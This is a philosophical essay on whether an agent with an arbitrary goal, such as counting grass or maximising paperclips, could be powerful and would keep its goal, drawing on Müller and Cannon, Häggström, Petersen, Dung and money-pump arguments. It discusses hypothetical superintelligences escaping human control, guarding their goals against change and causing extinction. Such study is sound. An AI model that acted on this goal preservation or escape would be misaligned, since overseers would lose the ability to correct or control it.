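Donald Davidson asked how an observer can work out what someone believes and wants. Suppose a woman puts up an umbrella. She may think it is raining and want to stay dry, or think the sun is dangerous and want shade, or think a friend is watching and want to signal to him. Countless other combinations of belief and desire would also fit what she does. Davidson argued that an interpreter can choose among them only by assuming that the other person is largely right and largely reasonable, by the interpreter's own standards. In *Mental Events* (1970) he wrote that we look for a theory that finds the other person consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". Philosophers call this the *principle of charity*. Davidson thought it was a requirement of interpretation, not a kindness, because without it an observer would have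 no basis for ascribing beliefs or desires to anyone.

### What would make the agent weak

Suppose these arguments succeed, and a grass counter has no reason for its goal. We might conclude that reason does not require it to earn the machine, or that it is not an agent in the full sense because it never acts for reasons. Neither conclusion implies that it will fail to earn the machine or will go about it badly, and only such a failure would make it less powerful. Similarly, a woman may lock her front door every night even though no rule requires her to.

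None of these philosophers argues that an agent with a senseless goal will take ineffective means. Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, distinguishes recommending an action from predicting it. Saying that a man with a bad tooth ought to see a dentist is a recommendation, while saying that a man who left the office an hour ago ought to be home by now is a prediction. She accepts that we can reliably predict that people will be motivated to take the means to their ends, but argues that a reliable pattern isn't enough to make something a principle of reason. If people reliably cried and stamped their feet when criticised, nobody would think that reason required them to.

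Korsgaard connects agency with taking means, but her argument starts from a failure to take them. She says that if timidity, idleness or depression always derailed her, she would never really will an end, and she would not exist as an agent. To show that a grass counter must be weak, someone would have to argue from the worthlessness of its end to a failure to take the means. An agent that has worked steadily at a worthless goal for ten years does well on Korsgaard's test. Critics also point out that occasional lapses would not threaten anyone's status as an agent, so her argument gives no reason to take the means every time.

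Stephen Finlay (2009) doubts that there is an instrumental norm for anyone to break. He argues that someone who believes a means is necessary for an end, but doesn't intend that means, doesn't really intend the end. On this view, an agent that intends to count as much grass as possible, and believes it must earn a machine to do so, already intends to earn one. The lack of an instrumental norm therefore can't hold it back.

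Many philosophers think this is too simple. *Instrumental Rationality* repeats an example of Broome's, in which a man knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only through an open window. He intends to live, yet he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the fire kills him. If this is possible, people can intend an end and neglect a means they know is necessary, and Finlay is wrong. But wanting to live is a very sensible goal, so the example doesn't suggest that people with senseless goals are more likely to fail in this way.

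Whether a means will work is a question of fact, and *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* separates it from the question of whether to take that means. Kant compared a doctor who wants to cure a patient with a poisoner who wants to kill one. Both need to know what a given dose will do, just as the grass counter and the cook both need to know whether the machine works.

### Sticking to a goal

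One of Korsgaard's remarks does bear on power. She says that to stay committed to an end despite distraction and weakness, she seems to need something to say to herself about why she is pursuing it, and something better than that she wanted it yesterday. Large projects take a long time and bring many temptations to stop, so an agent with nothing to say for its goal might give up before it had earned the machine.

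Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, disagrees. He imagines resolving, in a spiteful mood, to burn all his roommate's books, though he doesn't believe that this is good in any way. As he carries them into the yard, he can tell himself that this is what he has resolved to do. He sees no reason why people should need to justify their intentions to themselves before they can carry them out. Someone who thinks he shouldn't buy a bottle of rum may keep looking for one after finding that the first shop is closed and the second has none. Wallace calls skill in pursuing ends that one doesn't endorse "cleverness", and mentions many people's extraordinary talent for procrastination.

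Wallace admits such intentions are a poor basis for long-term plans. A man who believes he ought to spend next Saturday in the office can't make much use of an intention to stay at home and watch the game, because he hopes he won't act on it. Wallace also thinks the book burner would almost certainly stop if he became interested in a football match on television.

This is a real weakness, and it could ruin a project that takes years. But Wallace's examples are of people who act against their own judgement and who care about other things. The man who plans to watch the game believes that he should be at work, and the book burner also likes football. People who disapprove of their own worthless goals are the most exposed to this weakness. An agent that cared only about grass would have nothing to distract it, and if it never judged that it ought to be doing something else, it would have no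 doubts to overcome.

### Agents and shmagents

Some Kantians hold that certain requirements of reason are *constitutive* of agency, meaning that nothing counts as an agent unless those requirements guide it. Korsgaard compares them with the rules of English grammar. Someone who ignored all of those rules would not be speaking English. If the requirements of reason include having reasons for one's ends, the grass counter may not be an agent.

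David Enoch's *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) contains a well-known objection to deriving requirements in this way. He imagines a *shmagent*, which is very like an agent but lacks some aim that agents must have. If a Kantian told it that it wasn't a real agent, it could reply that it was happy to be a shmagent and ask why it should be an agent instead. Enoch compares this with chess. Trying to checkmate the opponent may be part of what it is to play chess, but that gives someone a reason to try only if they have a reason to play.

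Enoch's objection concerns what an agent has reason to do, but the same question is useful for thinking about power. A tourist who points at a ticket window isn't speaking English, but he may still get on the train. Similarly, a shmagent with a counting machine, like Bostrom's "optimization process", would have the same effects whether or not we called it an agent.

Kantians usually reply that agency is inescapable. Korsgaard writes in *Self-Constitution* (2009) that human beings are "condemned to choice and action", because even a person who resolves to stand still has chosen to do so. Others add that anyone who asks why they should be an agent is already looking for reasons, which is something agents do. This may be a good answer to a person who asks Enoch's question, but it doesn't apply to a grass counter that never asks it. If the grass counter does ask, this reply implies that it is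 an agent, so we can't argue that it is weak on the grounds that it isn't one.

A grass counter might be fully self-governing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes a person who cannot revise their ends but doesn't know it. After careful reflection, this person decides to take the means to those ends, and seems to govern themselves in doing so. An agent can deliberate a good deal even if its goal cannot change.

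A Kantian could also deny that a shmagent could do what agents do. In *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard says that a person who reasons puts the premises together and so brings himself to the conclusion, whereas a belief that merely happens to him involves no reasoning. She compares this to the difference between jumping off a cliff and being made to fall. Perhaps beliefs would only ever happen to a shmagent, and it would be helpless whenever a plan required putting several of them together. That would make it weak, but we couldn't tell from its goal whether it had this problem. We would have to give it unfamiliar tasks and see whether it could combine what it knew.

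### Whether an observer could tell what the agent wants

Davidson's principle raises a different doubt. If observers can ascribe goals only to agents they find largely reasonable, they may have no grounds for saying that a wholly senseless agent wants to count grass. They then could not predict its behaviour from that goal, and it would be unclear what they meant by calling it good at getting what it wants.

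However, an interpreter only has to find the agent reasonable on the whole, and one strange desire still leaves much to agree about. A man who earns money for a counting machine, avoids dishonest sellers, oils the machine and brings it indoors when it rains must have many beliefs about money, people, machinery and weather, most of them true. An interpreter who shares so many of these beliefs can easily accept that he also wants to count grass. Anscombe herself wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", and the man's efforts to count grass are such a sign.

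Quinn's radio man is more puzzling because he does so little. If he only turns on radios that he happens to pass, an observer might call it a tic and doubt that he wants anything. But suppose he also saves up to visit towns with more radios, learns to pick locks, and returns when the owners have switched the radios off. It would be hard to explain his behavior without saying that he wants the radios to be on. In general, the more resourceful an agent is, the easier it is to say what it wants. So there is least reason to doubt that an agent has goals when it is the kind of agent most likely to be powerful.

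The doubt is more serious if *all* of an agent's beliefs and desires seem senseless. Davidson would deny that such a thing had a mind, and if its behavior had no pattern, it could hardly carry out a plan. It might still do a lot of damage, as a flood does, but people wouldn't need to worry about it outwitting them.

Interpreting a capable agent charitably can also mislead observers. Neighbours who see a man counting grass in the park will look for a sensible explanation, and may decide that he is surveying the lawns for the council. They will then wrongly expect him to stop when the survey is finished and to leave their gardens alone, which gives him more time to count before anyone tries to stop him.

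## The view that a general reasoner would reject an arbitrary goal

An agent whose goal is to count grass, and which can learn about machinery, money and its neighbours, can presumably also learn about itself and its goal. Some philosophers think that an agent this capable would ask whether counting grass was worth doing, see that it wasn't, and stop. They accept that an agent can plan well for a senseless goal, but they think any agent clever enough to be dangerous would give that goal up.

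### Too narrow to escape, or wide enough to ask questions

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) make this case against a common argument that AI could destroy humanity. The argument's first premise is that people may well build a superintelligent AI, which would be out of human control. Its second premise is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. If both are true, an uncontrollable AI might have a goal that leads to human extinction.

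Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think that "intelligence" means something different in each, much as "irrational" can describe either a bad goal or bad planning. Bostrom describes a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human beings "in virtually all domains of interest". Müller and Cannon call this *general intelligence* and think an AI would need it to escape human control. When Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding the means to a given end, which they call *instrumental intelligence*.

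The argument works only if "intelligence" keeps one meaning throughout, so Müller and Cannon test each meaning in turn. Suppose it means instrumental intelligence. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any person, and nobody expects them to take over the world. A chess program has no information about anything beyond the board, not even what the pieces look like. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had imagined a more worrying chess computer, which realises that it would play better with more computing power, a secure supply of electricity and weaker opponents. Müller and Cannon point out that this computer is no longer thinking only about chess moves, so it goes beyond what they call the *frame* of its task, the range of things it treats as relevant.

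People easily reconsider their goals. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon also compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They argue that an AI that escaped human control would have to think like the general. They ask why an AI that can realise that winning at chess depends on the electricity supply couldn't also realise that some things matter more than chess.

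Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a hugely improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. People who fear such a program expect it to think that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet they apparently don't expect it to think that winning by skill is more honourable than winning by bribery, that it should avoid stabbing people because stabbing hurts them, or that some goals are better than others. Müller and Cannon list fourteen such thoughts, four that the program could supposedly have and ten that it couldn't, and say the line between the two groups seems arbitrary.

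However, the general gives up the battle to win the war, without asking whether the war is worth winning. The chess computer looks beyond the board to play better chess, and the grass counter stops counting for 20 days to earn a machine that serves the same goal of counting grass. An agent could follow any line of thought that helped with its final goal and ignore the rest, which would be a clear enough limit on its reasoning. Müller and Cannon allow that there may be a range of cases between purely instrumental intelligence and unlimited reflection on goals, and that designers might find a middle way.

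### Being able to question a goal and giving it up

Müller and Cannon think that if "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument, its defenders have to explain why such an agent would keep pursuing a bad goal. The agent might be unable to reflect on its goals, or able to but never do so. It might reflect on them without ever revising them, or revise them without acting on the result. To Müller and Cannon, all of these seem to conflict with the fact that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

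The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, because by definition it can do any kind of thinking that people can. He also agrees that it would act on a revised goal, because in AI research a system's goal is whatever it acts towards. He leaves open how often it would think about its final goal, which might depend on its design. He mainly disagrees about whether reflection would lead it to revise that goal.

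He imagines a superintelligent paperclip maker that begins to wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Because it hasn't changed its goal yet, it judges both goals by how many paperclips they would lead to, and its current goal nearly always leads to more. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung argues similarly that such an agent would probably be able to reconsider its goal but might have no motive to change it. In a short summary of that paper, Dung compares the agent to someone who wants their football team to win. If they stopped wanting this, they might join the other side, which would be bad for the team.

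There are exceptions. In another of Häggström's stories, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker and orders it to make preserving ecosystems its goal. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The paperclip maker rewrites its own goal because it works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, which is what it wanted originally.

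Häggström also thinks that Müller and Cannon's list fails to distinguish between thoughts an agent can consider and thoughts it can conclude are true. A superintelligent Go program could consider all fourteen thoughts on the list, but whether it accepted each one would depend on whether it was true, since greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe something false. Suppose the thought is that killing everyone is bad, other things being equal. If "bad" means that the program would win fewer games, the thought is false and the program will reject it. If "bad" means that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, or leave less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the program can agree and still carry on with its plans, because its only goal is to win at Go.

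### Whether the reply assumes a fixed goal

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip maker couldn't rise above its narrow outlook and see that, by some deeper measure, ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that an AI that did this would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

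This answer makes the claim true by definition, because it counts something as a paperclip maximiser only if no moral argument could win it over. We still don't know whether a very intelligent agent could be a paperclip maximiser in that sense. Häggström admits that there is "a bit of circularity" in his answer, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of the theory he is defending. His opponents also make an assumption, that a reflecting agent could judge its goal by some standard it doesn't yet care about.

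Some philosophers also doubt that an agent with a definite goal has to protect it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent is instrumentally irrational only if it fails to take the means to a goal it has, and an agent that drops its goal no longer has it. In a critic's adaptation of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and knows she will lose this desire overnight unless she presses a button. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and wakes up with no wish to finish. On their view, she never neglected a goal she had at the time. The critic replies that she went wrong when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall then and knew she wouldn't get one.

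In an online discussion of the paper, Southan says that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and that the argument is not a prediction of what agents will do. To predict that, we need to know how the agent evaluates its future. Suppose the grass counter has just earned its machine, with 80 days left, and expects to count 800,000 blades. Someone offers it a philosophy book that takes no time to read but has a 1 in 10 chance of persuading it to give up counting grass for good. An agent that cares about the total number of blades won't read the book, because doing so would reduce the total by 80,000 blades on average. An agent that judges each day by whatever it will want on that day has no such reason to refuse, because if the book persuades it, it will no longer want to count grass.

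Either kind of agent seems possible. The kind that judges each day by that day's goal might be easy to reform, but a commenter in the same discussion points out that it would also want to swap its goal for a very easy one. It might then become lazy instead of good. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that even when an agent's desires are chosen at random, instrumental rationality biases it towards keeping them.

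### Why people change what they care about

Since people sometimes give up long-held goals, it would be strange if a more intelligent agent never did. Müller and Cannon think that even someone brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on this goal and revise it. Häggström suspects that we are flexible because we are confused about our final goals and try out various ways of living until one seems to suit us. A superintelligent paperclip maker, by contrast, would know exactly what it wanted. The closest human comparison he can think of is an addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin.

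Dung suggests that an AI's final goal might be more like our basic drives for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. The comparison with food isn't perfect, because hunger strikers refuse to eat, but they do so for a cause they already care about. Dung adds that AI systems may differ from us, since engineers can train many of them to pursue almost any reward.

Scrooge, in Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, also has other concerns to draw on. Before he gives up his love of money, a ghost reminds him that he was fond of his sister as a boy and enjoyed his first employer's Christmas parties. An agent that has only ever cared about grass has no earlier concerns to be reminded of. Müller and Cannon's argument is therefore more persuasive about agents with many loosely connected concerns, such as human beings, than about an agent that wants only one thing.

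### Working out what counts as a paperclip

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, gives a reason to think that even a paperclip maker would have to reflect on its goal. To make as many paperclips as possible, a very capable agent would need to know whether to count staples, clips only 20 nanometres long, clips that would snap as soon as anyone used them, or clips in a computer simulation. It would also need to know whether something is still a paperclip when there is no paper left to clip. Programmers couldn't settle every such question in advance, so the agent would have to learn part of its goal.

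It is hard to see how an agent could learn a final goal. If the agent corrects its goal by some standard, then meeting that standard seems to have been its real final goal. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and the agent hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this *Hume's dilemma*. He answers that the standard is coherence, which guides reasoning but is too formal to be a goal itself. A man who wants to be happy has to work out what his happiness would consist of by adjusting his vague wishes, his plans and his beliefs about the world until they fit together. Petersen thinks the paperclip maker would have to reason in the same way.

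Petersen then argues that an agent's goals must also be coherent over time. He borrows Sharon Street's example of Hortense, a woman with the same indifference as Parfit's man. Hortense books painful operations for Tuesdays to save money on anaesthetic. She knows that she will be horrified and cancel when Tuesday comes, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. To Petersen, she looks more like two agents in conflict than one agent with an odd preference. He accepts that another of Street's characters is coherent, a man who still feels pain on Tuesdays but doesn't mind it on those days.

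On this account, a coherent agent treats its future selves as partners in a single project. If the agent is a program that can copy itself, there may be no clear difference between its future selves and its descendants, so it would treat them all as partners. Petersen extends the project back to the agent's designers. The agent got its goal from them, so it should interpret that goal in light of their own goals. People want paperclips that hold paper, so an agent built to make paperclips would try to make useful ones, which is a much less threatening goal. If its designer was a mad scientist who wanted revenge on her old boss at an office supply store, it would look beyond her goals to those of the people who had influenced her, and eventually to everyone's. Petersen thinks ethical reasoning is more or less the process of making one's own goals cohere with everyone's.

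The step backwards is the least convincing, because an agent can know why its makers gave it a goal without sharing their reasons. Many people who know that natural selection favoured sexual desire because it led to children still use contraception. An agent can also make a vague goal more precise without improving it. The grass counter must decide whether a seedling counts as a blade, but it can do this without considering anyone else's interests.

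Petersen accepts that his argument may not apply to an agent with a goal so simple that it has nothing to learn. For example, programmers might specify a paperclip by its alloy, shape and size. Because the argument also depends on every step being right, he puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

### Seeing that Tuesdays don't matter

A more direct argument is that some goals are in fact worthless, and good reasoners discover facts. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for eventually leaving most high-stakes decisions to AIs that change their values in response to moral arguments. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, had earlier challenged the orthogonality thesis with Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The blogger argued that a fully rational person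 would recognise that the day of the week has no bearing on how bad a pain is, and would start to care about Tuesdays. On the same reasoning, an AI vastly more intelligent than any human would recognise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. To take over the world, it would have to learn a great deal of mathematics, which, like morality, isn't about anything it could see or touch. The blogger thinks it would be odd if such a mind could discover mathematical truths and still miss moral ones.

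According to *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025), David Pearce thinks that pain and pleasure reveal what is bad and good, and that any advanced AI that could examine its own pain and pleasure would therefore discover moral facts. His argument wouldn't apply to an AI that felt nothing.

The Tuesday man is an awkward example for this argument, because he already knows all there is to know about Tuesdays and fails to respond to it. Parfit calls this irrational but doesn't claim that more thought would correct it. The comparison with mathematics may also fail, because a mistake in arithmetic will eventually contradict something else the reasoner accepts, while the desire to count grass may never contradict anything. Moral realists can answer that good reasoners also grasp some truths directly, without having to find a contradiction.

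In the 2026 essay, Bentham's Bulldog doesn't rely on intelligence alone to produce good values. The blogger wants strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden motives, tests of their philosophical ability, and a period in which they make less important decisions, such as running a company, before people hand over control. The blogger also warns that misaligned AIs would have alien values, and that putting an AI in charge after just any process of reflection could be disastrous. These precautions are reasonable for someone who thinks that many capable reasoners would reform themselves, but someone who was sure that all of them would wouldn't need them.

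### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Häggström concedes that most of his reply would fail if three claims about morality were all true: there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and knowing it compels the agent to act on it. The third claim is a very strong form of moral internalism. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, but he says that if it is true, we can expect the paperclip maker to give up making paperclips.

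Following a suggestion of Armstrong's, he pictures an agent's goal as a point that moves through the space of possible goals as the agent reflects. The point could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but only at the goal that morality prescribes if the Tall Order is true. There might also be more than one resting place but far fewer than there are possible goals, and the agent's starting goal would then determine which one it reached.

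*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will adopt objective values whether or not its designers want it to. But an AI might be able to outwit people without being a moral agent in the sense the argument requires.

Dung accepts that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at answering moral questions and writing papers on ethics, but it still might not care about the answers. Müller and Cannon also consider this possibility, and ask whether such an AI would be dangerous, since it might have no motivation at all. But an AI without moral motives can have a very strong motive to make paperclips. Bentham's Bulldog observes that people who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely change their behaviour, which suggests that moral conclusions often have little effect even on people capable of moral feeling.

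Many internalists say only that a sincere moral judgement moves people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and an AI might be neither. Dung sets these weaker versions aside and argues that even strong internalism, the view that nobody could make such a judgement and be completely unmoved, doesn't rule out a dangerous superintelligence.

Dung's argument concerns *amoralists*, people who understand morality very well but don't care about it. An example would be a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent advice about what people ought to do but never feels the slightest inclination to follow it. Psychopaths may be real examples. Strong internalists usually accept that such a professor could exist, but they say he doesn't genuinely judge that he ought to keep his promises, because he uses the word "ought" without meaning it or lacks the concept. Dung concludes that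 internalism is about what counts as a moral judgement and doesn't predict what effects an agent's thoughts will have. If an AI said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, a strong internalist would have to say that it hadn't made a sincere moral judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting".

An internalist could reply that a superintelligence is better than people at everything, so it must be able to make sincere moral judgements, and would therefore be moved by them. This reply makes caring about morality part of the definition of superintelligence, and a definition doesn't change what an AI can do. The internalist would have to show that an AI couldn't surpass people in every other way without caring about morality. Peter Railton's hypothesis that moral learning and other kinds of learning depend on each other might help them show this.

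In a 2020 survey that Dung also cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both, but the true figure is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. The argument also requires that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover moral truths, and that these truths would override its other motives. The figures don't show whether any of these views are true, but they suggest that few specialists would accept everything the argument needs.

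### What the agent can do before it changes its mind

An agent that will eventually abandon a senseless goal can still pursue it effectively until then. Suppose Müller and Cannon are right about the grass counter, and on day 60 it sees that counting grass is pointless and stops. By then it has spent 20 days earning its machine and 40 days using it, and has counted 400,000 blades, four times what it could have counted by hand in the full 100 days. If its goal had been to demolish buildings, abandoning the goal would not restore the ones it had already demolished.

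The more intelligent an agent has to be to recognize that its goal is arbitrary, the more it can do before then. When it changes its mind, it also keeps its skills and its machine, and can use them for whatever it now thinks is worthwhile. This might not be good for us. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligence might accept them, though they don't advocate this view. Häggström mentions a passage in which Bostrom supposes that pleasure is the only thing that matters. A superintelligence that acted on this would turn as much matter as it could, including human brains, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram.

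Müller and Cannon's view might still give us a reason to think that some agents with senseless goals are weak. If every general reasoner eventually gives up such a goal, then an agent that has been counting grass for ten years is probably not a general reasoner, and it might be helpless in unfamiliar situations. But this follows only if coping with unfamiliar situations requires the ability to question a final goal. The grass counter copes with them when it leaves the lawn, finds paid work and buys a machine, and it never has to ask whether grass is worth counting. Müller and Cannon themselves conclude that AI with only instrumental intelligence, which never questions its goals, could still do significant damage "if designed or used badly".

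## When an irrational goal makes an agent easier to defeat

A grass counter that never questions its goal may still do a lot of damage, but a rival might be able to exploit its odd desires. Whether a rival can depends less on how odd the desires are than on how they fit together. For example, philosophers have interpreted Parfit's man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays in several ways, and his indifference disrupts his own plans under only one of these interpretations.

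### Indifference that lasts and indifference that lapses

*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (Chappell 2009) describes Sharon Street's two versions of the man and adds a third. In one of Street's versions, the man is indifferent only to *future* Tuesdays. Like Hortense, he changes his mind when Tuesday comes and tries to undo what he arranged on Monday. Chappell says it is almost as if a new agent took over his body each Tuesday. Parfit's description fits this version.

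In Street's other version, the man, whom Chappell's post calls Indy, still feels pain on Tuesdays but doesn't mind it before, during or after. Perhaps because of some bizarre evolutionary history, Indy goes through a regular psychological cycle, and on Tuesdays he is as detached from pain as a Buddhist monk might be from hot coals. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded pain. Street thinks Indy is not so obviously irrational, because he doesn't suffer from his Tuesday pains in the ordinary way.

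Chappell replies that Indy may be responding to how the pain feels and not to the day of the week. To rule this out, Chappell imagines a man whose pain feels the same every day and who discounts some of it only because it falls on a Tuesday. This man must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, when a machine would make him believe it was Wednesday so that he couldn't detach himself. If Indy, given the same choice, picks Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he picks Tuesday, Chappell thinks he is as irrational as Parfit said.

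The difference between Indy and Chappell's man matters a great deal to whether the indifference is irrational, but it hardly affects what either man can do. Each wants the same thing on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, so each can make a plan and carry it out. Chappell's man has one weakness. His choices depend on what day he thinks it is, so a rival could mislead him by tampering with his calendar, though a wrong calendar would also mislead an ordinary person.

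### Two dollars a week

Suppose the man has an appointment on Wednesday for a mildly painful procedure. For 1 dollar, the hospital will move it to Tuesday, when a rougher surgeon is on duty and the pain will be severe. The mild pain is 3 units and the severe pain is 10, and he will pay up to 1 dollar to avoid each unit of pain he currently cares about.

If his indifference lapses every Tuesday, he will waste money. On Monday he doesn't care about Tuesday's pain, so he pays 1 dollar to move the procedure from Wednesday to Tuesday and avoid 3 units of pain. On Tuesday morning he faces 10 units of pain that he now minds, so he pays another dollar to move the procedure back to Wednesday, when it would cause only 3. He now has his original appointment and is 2 dollars poorer. If this happened every week, he would lose 104 dollars a year. The hospital could charge him even more, up to almost 3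 dollars each Monday and almost 7 each Tuesday.

He can prevent the loss by thinking ahead. On Monday he can predict that he will reverse any change the next morning, so he keeps his money, because paying would leave him with the same mild pain on Wednesday and cost him 2 dollars. He could also bind himself if the hospital charges an extra dollar for an appointment that nobody can change. He would then spend 2 dollars on Monday to avoid 3 units of pain that he cares about at the time. He will be furious on Tuesday but unable to change the appointment. A man whose indifference lasts doesn't need to bind himself, because he won't want to change the appointment back.

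| The man's indifference | What he pays | The pain he has |
|---|---|---|
| Lapses on Tuesday, and he doesn't think ahead | 2 dollars | Mild, on Wednesday |
| Lapses on Tuesday, and he thinks ahead | Nothing | Mild, on Wednesday |
| Lapses on Tuesday, and he binds himself | 2 dollars | Severe, on Tuesday |
| Lasts through Tuesday | 1 dollar | Severe, on Tuesday |

Thinking ahead lets the man keep his money, but it doesn't get him what he wants on Monday. Binding himself would get him that, but it costs money, and hired thugs like Hortense's would cost much more than a dollar.

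How much power an agent loses when his goals change depends on how many of his plans the change disrupts. A man whose attitude to pain changes on Tuesdays can still run a company on Tuesdays. A man who wanted to build a wall on six days of the week and knock it down on the seventh would lose much more, because however good he was at both jobs, he would never have more than six days' worth of wall.

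Ordinary goals can cause this kind of trouble too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* discusses series of choices, such as those behind addiction and environmental destruction, that serve a person badly even though each choice seems to serve them well. *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* combines two attitudes that many people would recognise in themselves: preferring, other things being equal, that pains be in the past and not the future, and being willing to give something up to make the worst possible outcome less bad. A person who has both attitudes strongly enough can face a series of choices that guarantees them more pain and no benefit. Many ordinary people have weaknesses of this kind and can still do harm, so such a weakness doesn't make an agent harmless.

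### Paying to go round in a circle

Preferences can also conflict without changing from day to day. An agent has *cyclic preferences* if it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In an example from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), you have a sweet tooth, but you prefer less sugar in your coffee when you can't taste the difference. You can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, so you prefer one lump to two, and two to three. But you can taste the difference between one lump and three, so you prefer three to one.

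A *money pump* is a series of trades that returns someone with such preferences to where they began, but with less money. In Gustafsson's example, set in 1955, a university has offered someone a full professorship at 5,000 dollars. The candidate prefers an assistant professorship at 6,000 dollars because it pays a lot more, and gives the dean 20 dollars to switch. The candidate then pays another 20 dollars to switch to an associate professorship at 5,500 dollars, which is more prestigious and pays only a little less. For the same reason, the candidate prefers the original full professorship to the associate one, and pays 20 dollars to get it back. The candidate now has the original offer again but has lost 60 dollars, and the dean can repeat the trades.

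The dean's scheme fails if the candidate knows about all three trades in advance and reasons backwards from the last one. The candidate would accept the last trade, from associate to full professor, so accepting the second would lead back to the full professorship at a total cost of 60 dollars. The candidate would rather remain an assistant professor. So the candidate makes the first trade and refuses the second, having paid 20 dollars once for a job they prefer to the full professorship.

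For a while many philosophers thought that foresight would always protect people in this way. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes a series of offers that defeats it. In the dean's office example, the dean first offers to let the candidate keep the full professorship, with no further offers, for 20 dollars. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer to exchange the post for the associate professorship for free. If the candidate refuses that too, the dean will offer the assistant professorship, also for free, and then stop.

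The candidate again reasons backward from the last offer, which is to swap the full professorship for the assistant professorship. The candidate would accept that swap. Refusing the earlier offer of the associate professorship would therefore lead to the assistant professorship, which the candidate likes less, so the candidate would accept the associate professorship. This means that refusing to pay at the start would lead to the associate professorship, and the candidate would rather pay 20 dollars and have the full professorship. So the candidate pays, although refusing every offer would have kept the same job for free. If a one-cent difference never changes which of two neighbouring options the candidate prefers, a longer series of such offers can get the candidate to pay more than a million dollars at the first offer.

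The candidate could have avoided this by deciding at the start to refuse everything and sticking to that. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, argues that someone who is good at logic and mathematics, and who prefers being better off, can be exploited only if they decide each issue separately instead of choosing a whole course of action at once. Choosing that way can be hard over long periods, because an agent's self-control may not reach far enough into the future. Rabinowicz therefore treats the money pump as conditional advice that an agent should avoid cyclic preferences if it makes its decisions one at a time.

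Gustafsson objects that sticking to the plan would itself be irrational. When the dean makes the last offer, the candidate prefers the assistant professorship, and having planned to refuse it is no reason to refuse. The candidate could instead adopt new preferences along with the plan, but needing new preferences to avoid exploitation suggests that something was wrong with the old ones. These objections are to the candidate's rationality, and a candidate who refuses all three offers for no good reason still has the job and the money.

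Gustafsson also says that the argument doesn't aim to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. To exploit the candidate, the dean has to know the candidate's preferences, control the order of the offers, and convince the candidate of what will happen next. An agent that could resist him by leaving the room would lose nothing. The damage also depends on what the cycle is about. A grass counter that has cyclic preferences about flavours of jam, but steady preferences about grass, can lose the money it spends on jam and still count grass just as well.

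Some departures from perfect coherence might be an advantage. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses *expected utility theory*, under which a coherent agent prefers the option with the highest expected score on its utility function. No real agent could follow this theory exactly in every decision, and trying to can take a lot of effort for little benefit, leaving less time for a goal such as counting grass. The paper also challenges the claim that an agent must be able to rank every pair of options. Gustafsson argues that agents with gaps in their rankings can be exploited, but the paper cites a rule for making choices over time that would protect them.

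### Maurice and the limits of coherence

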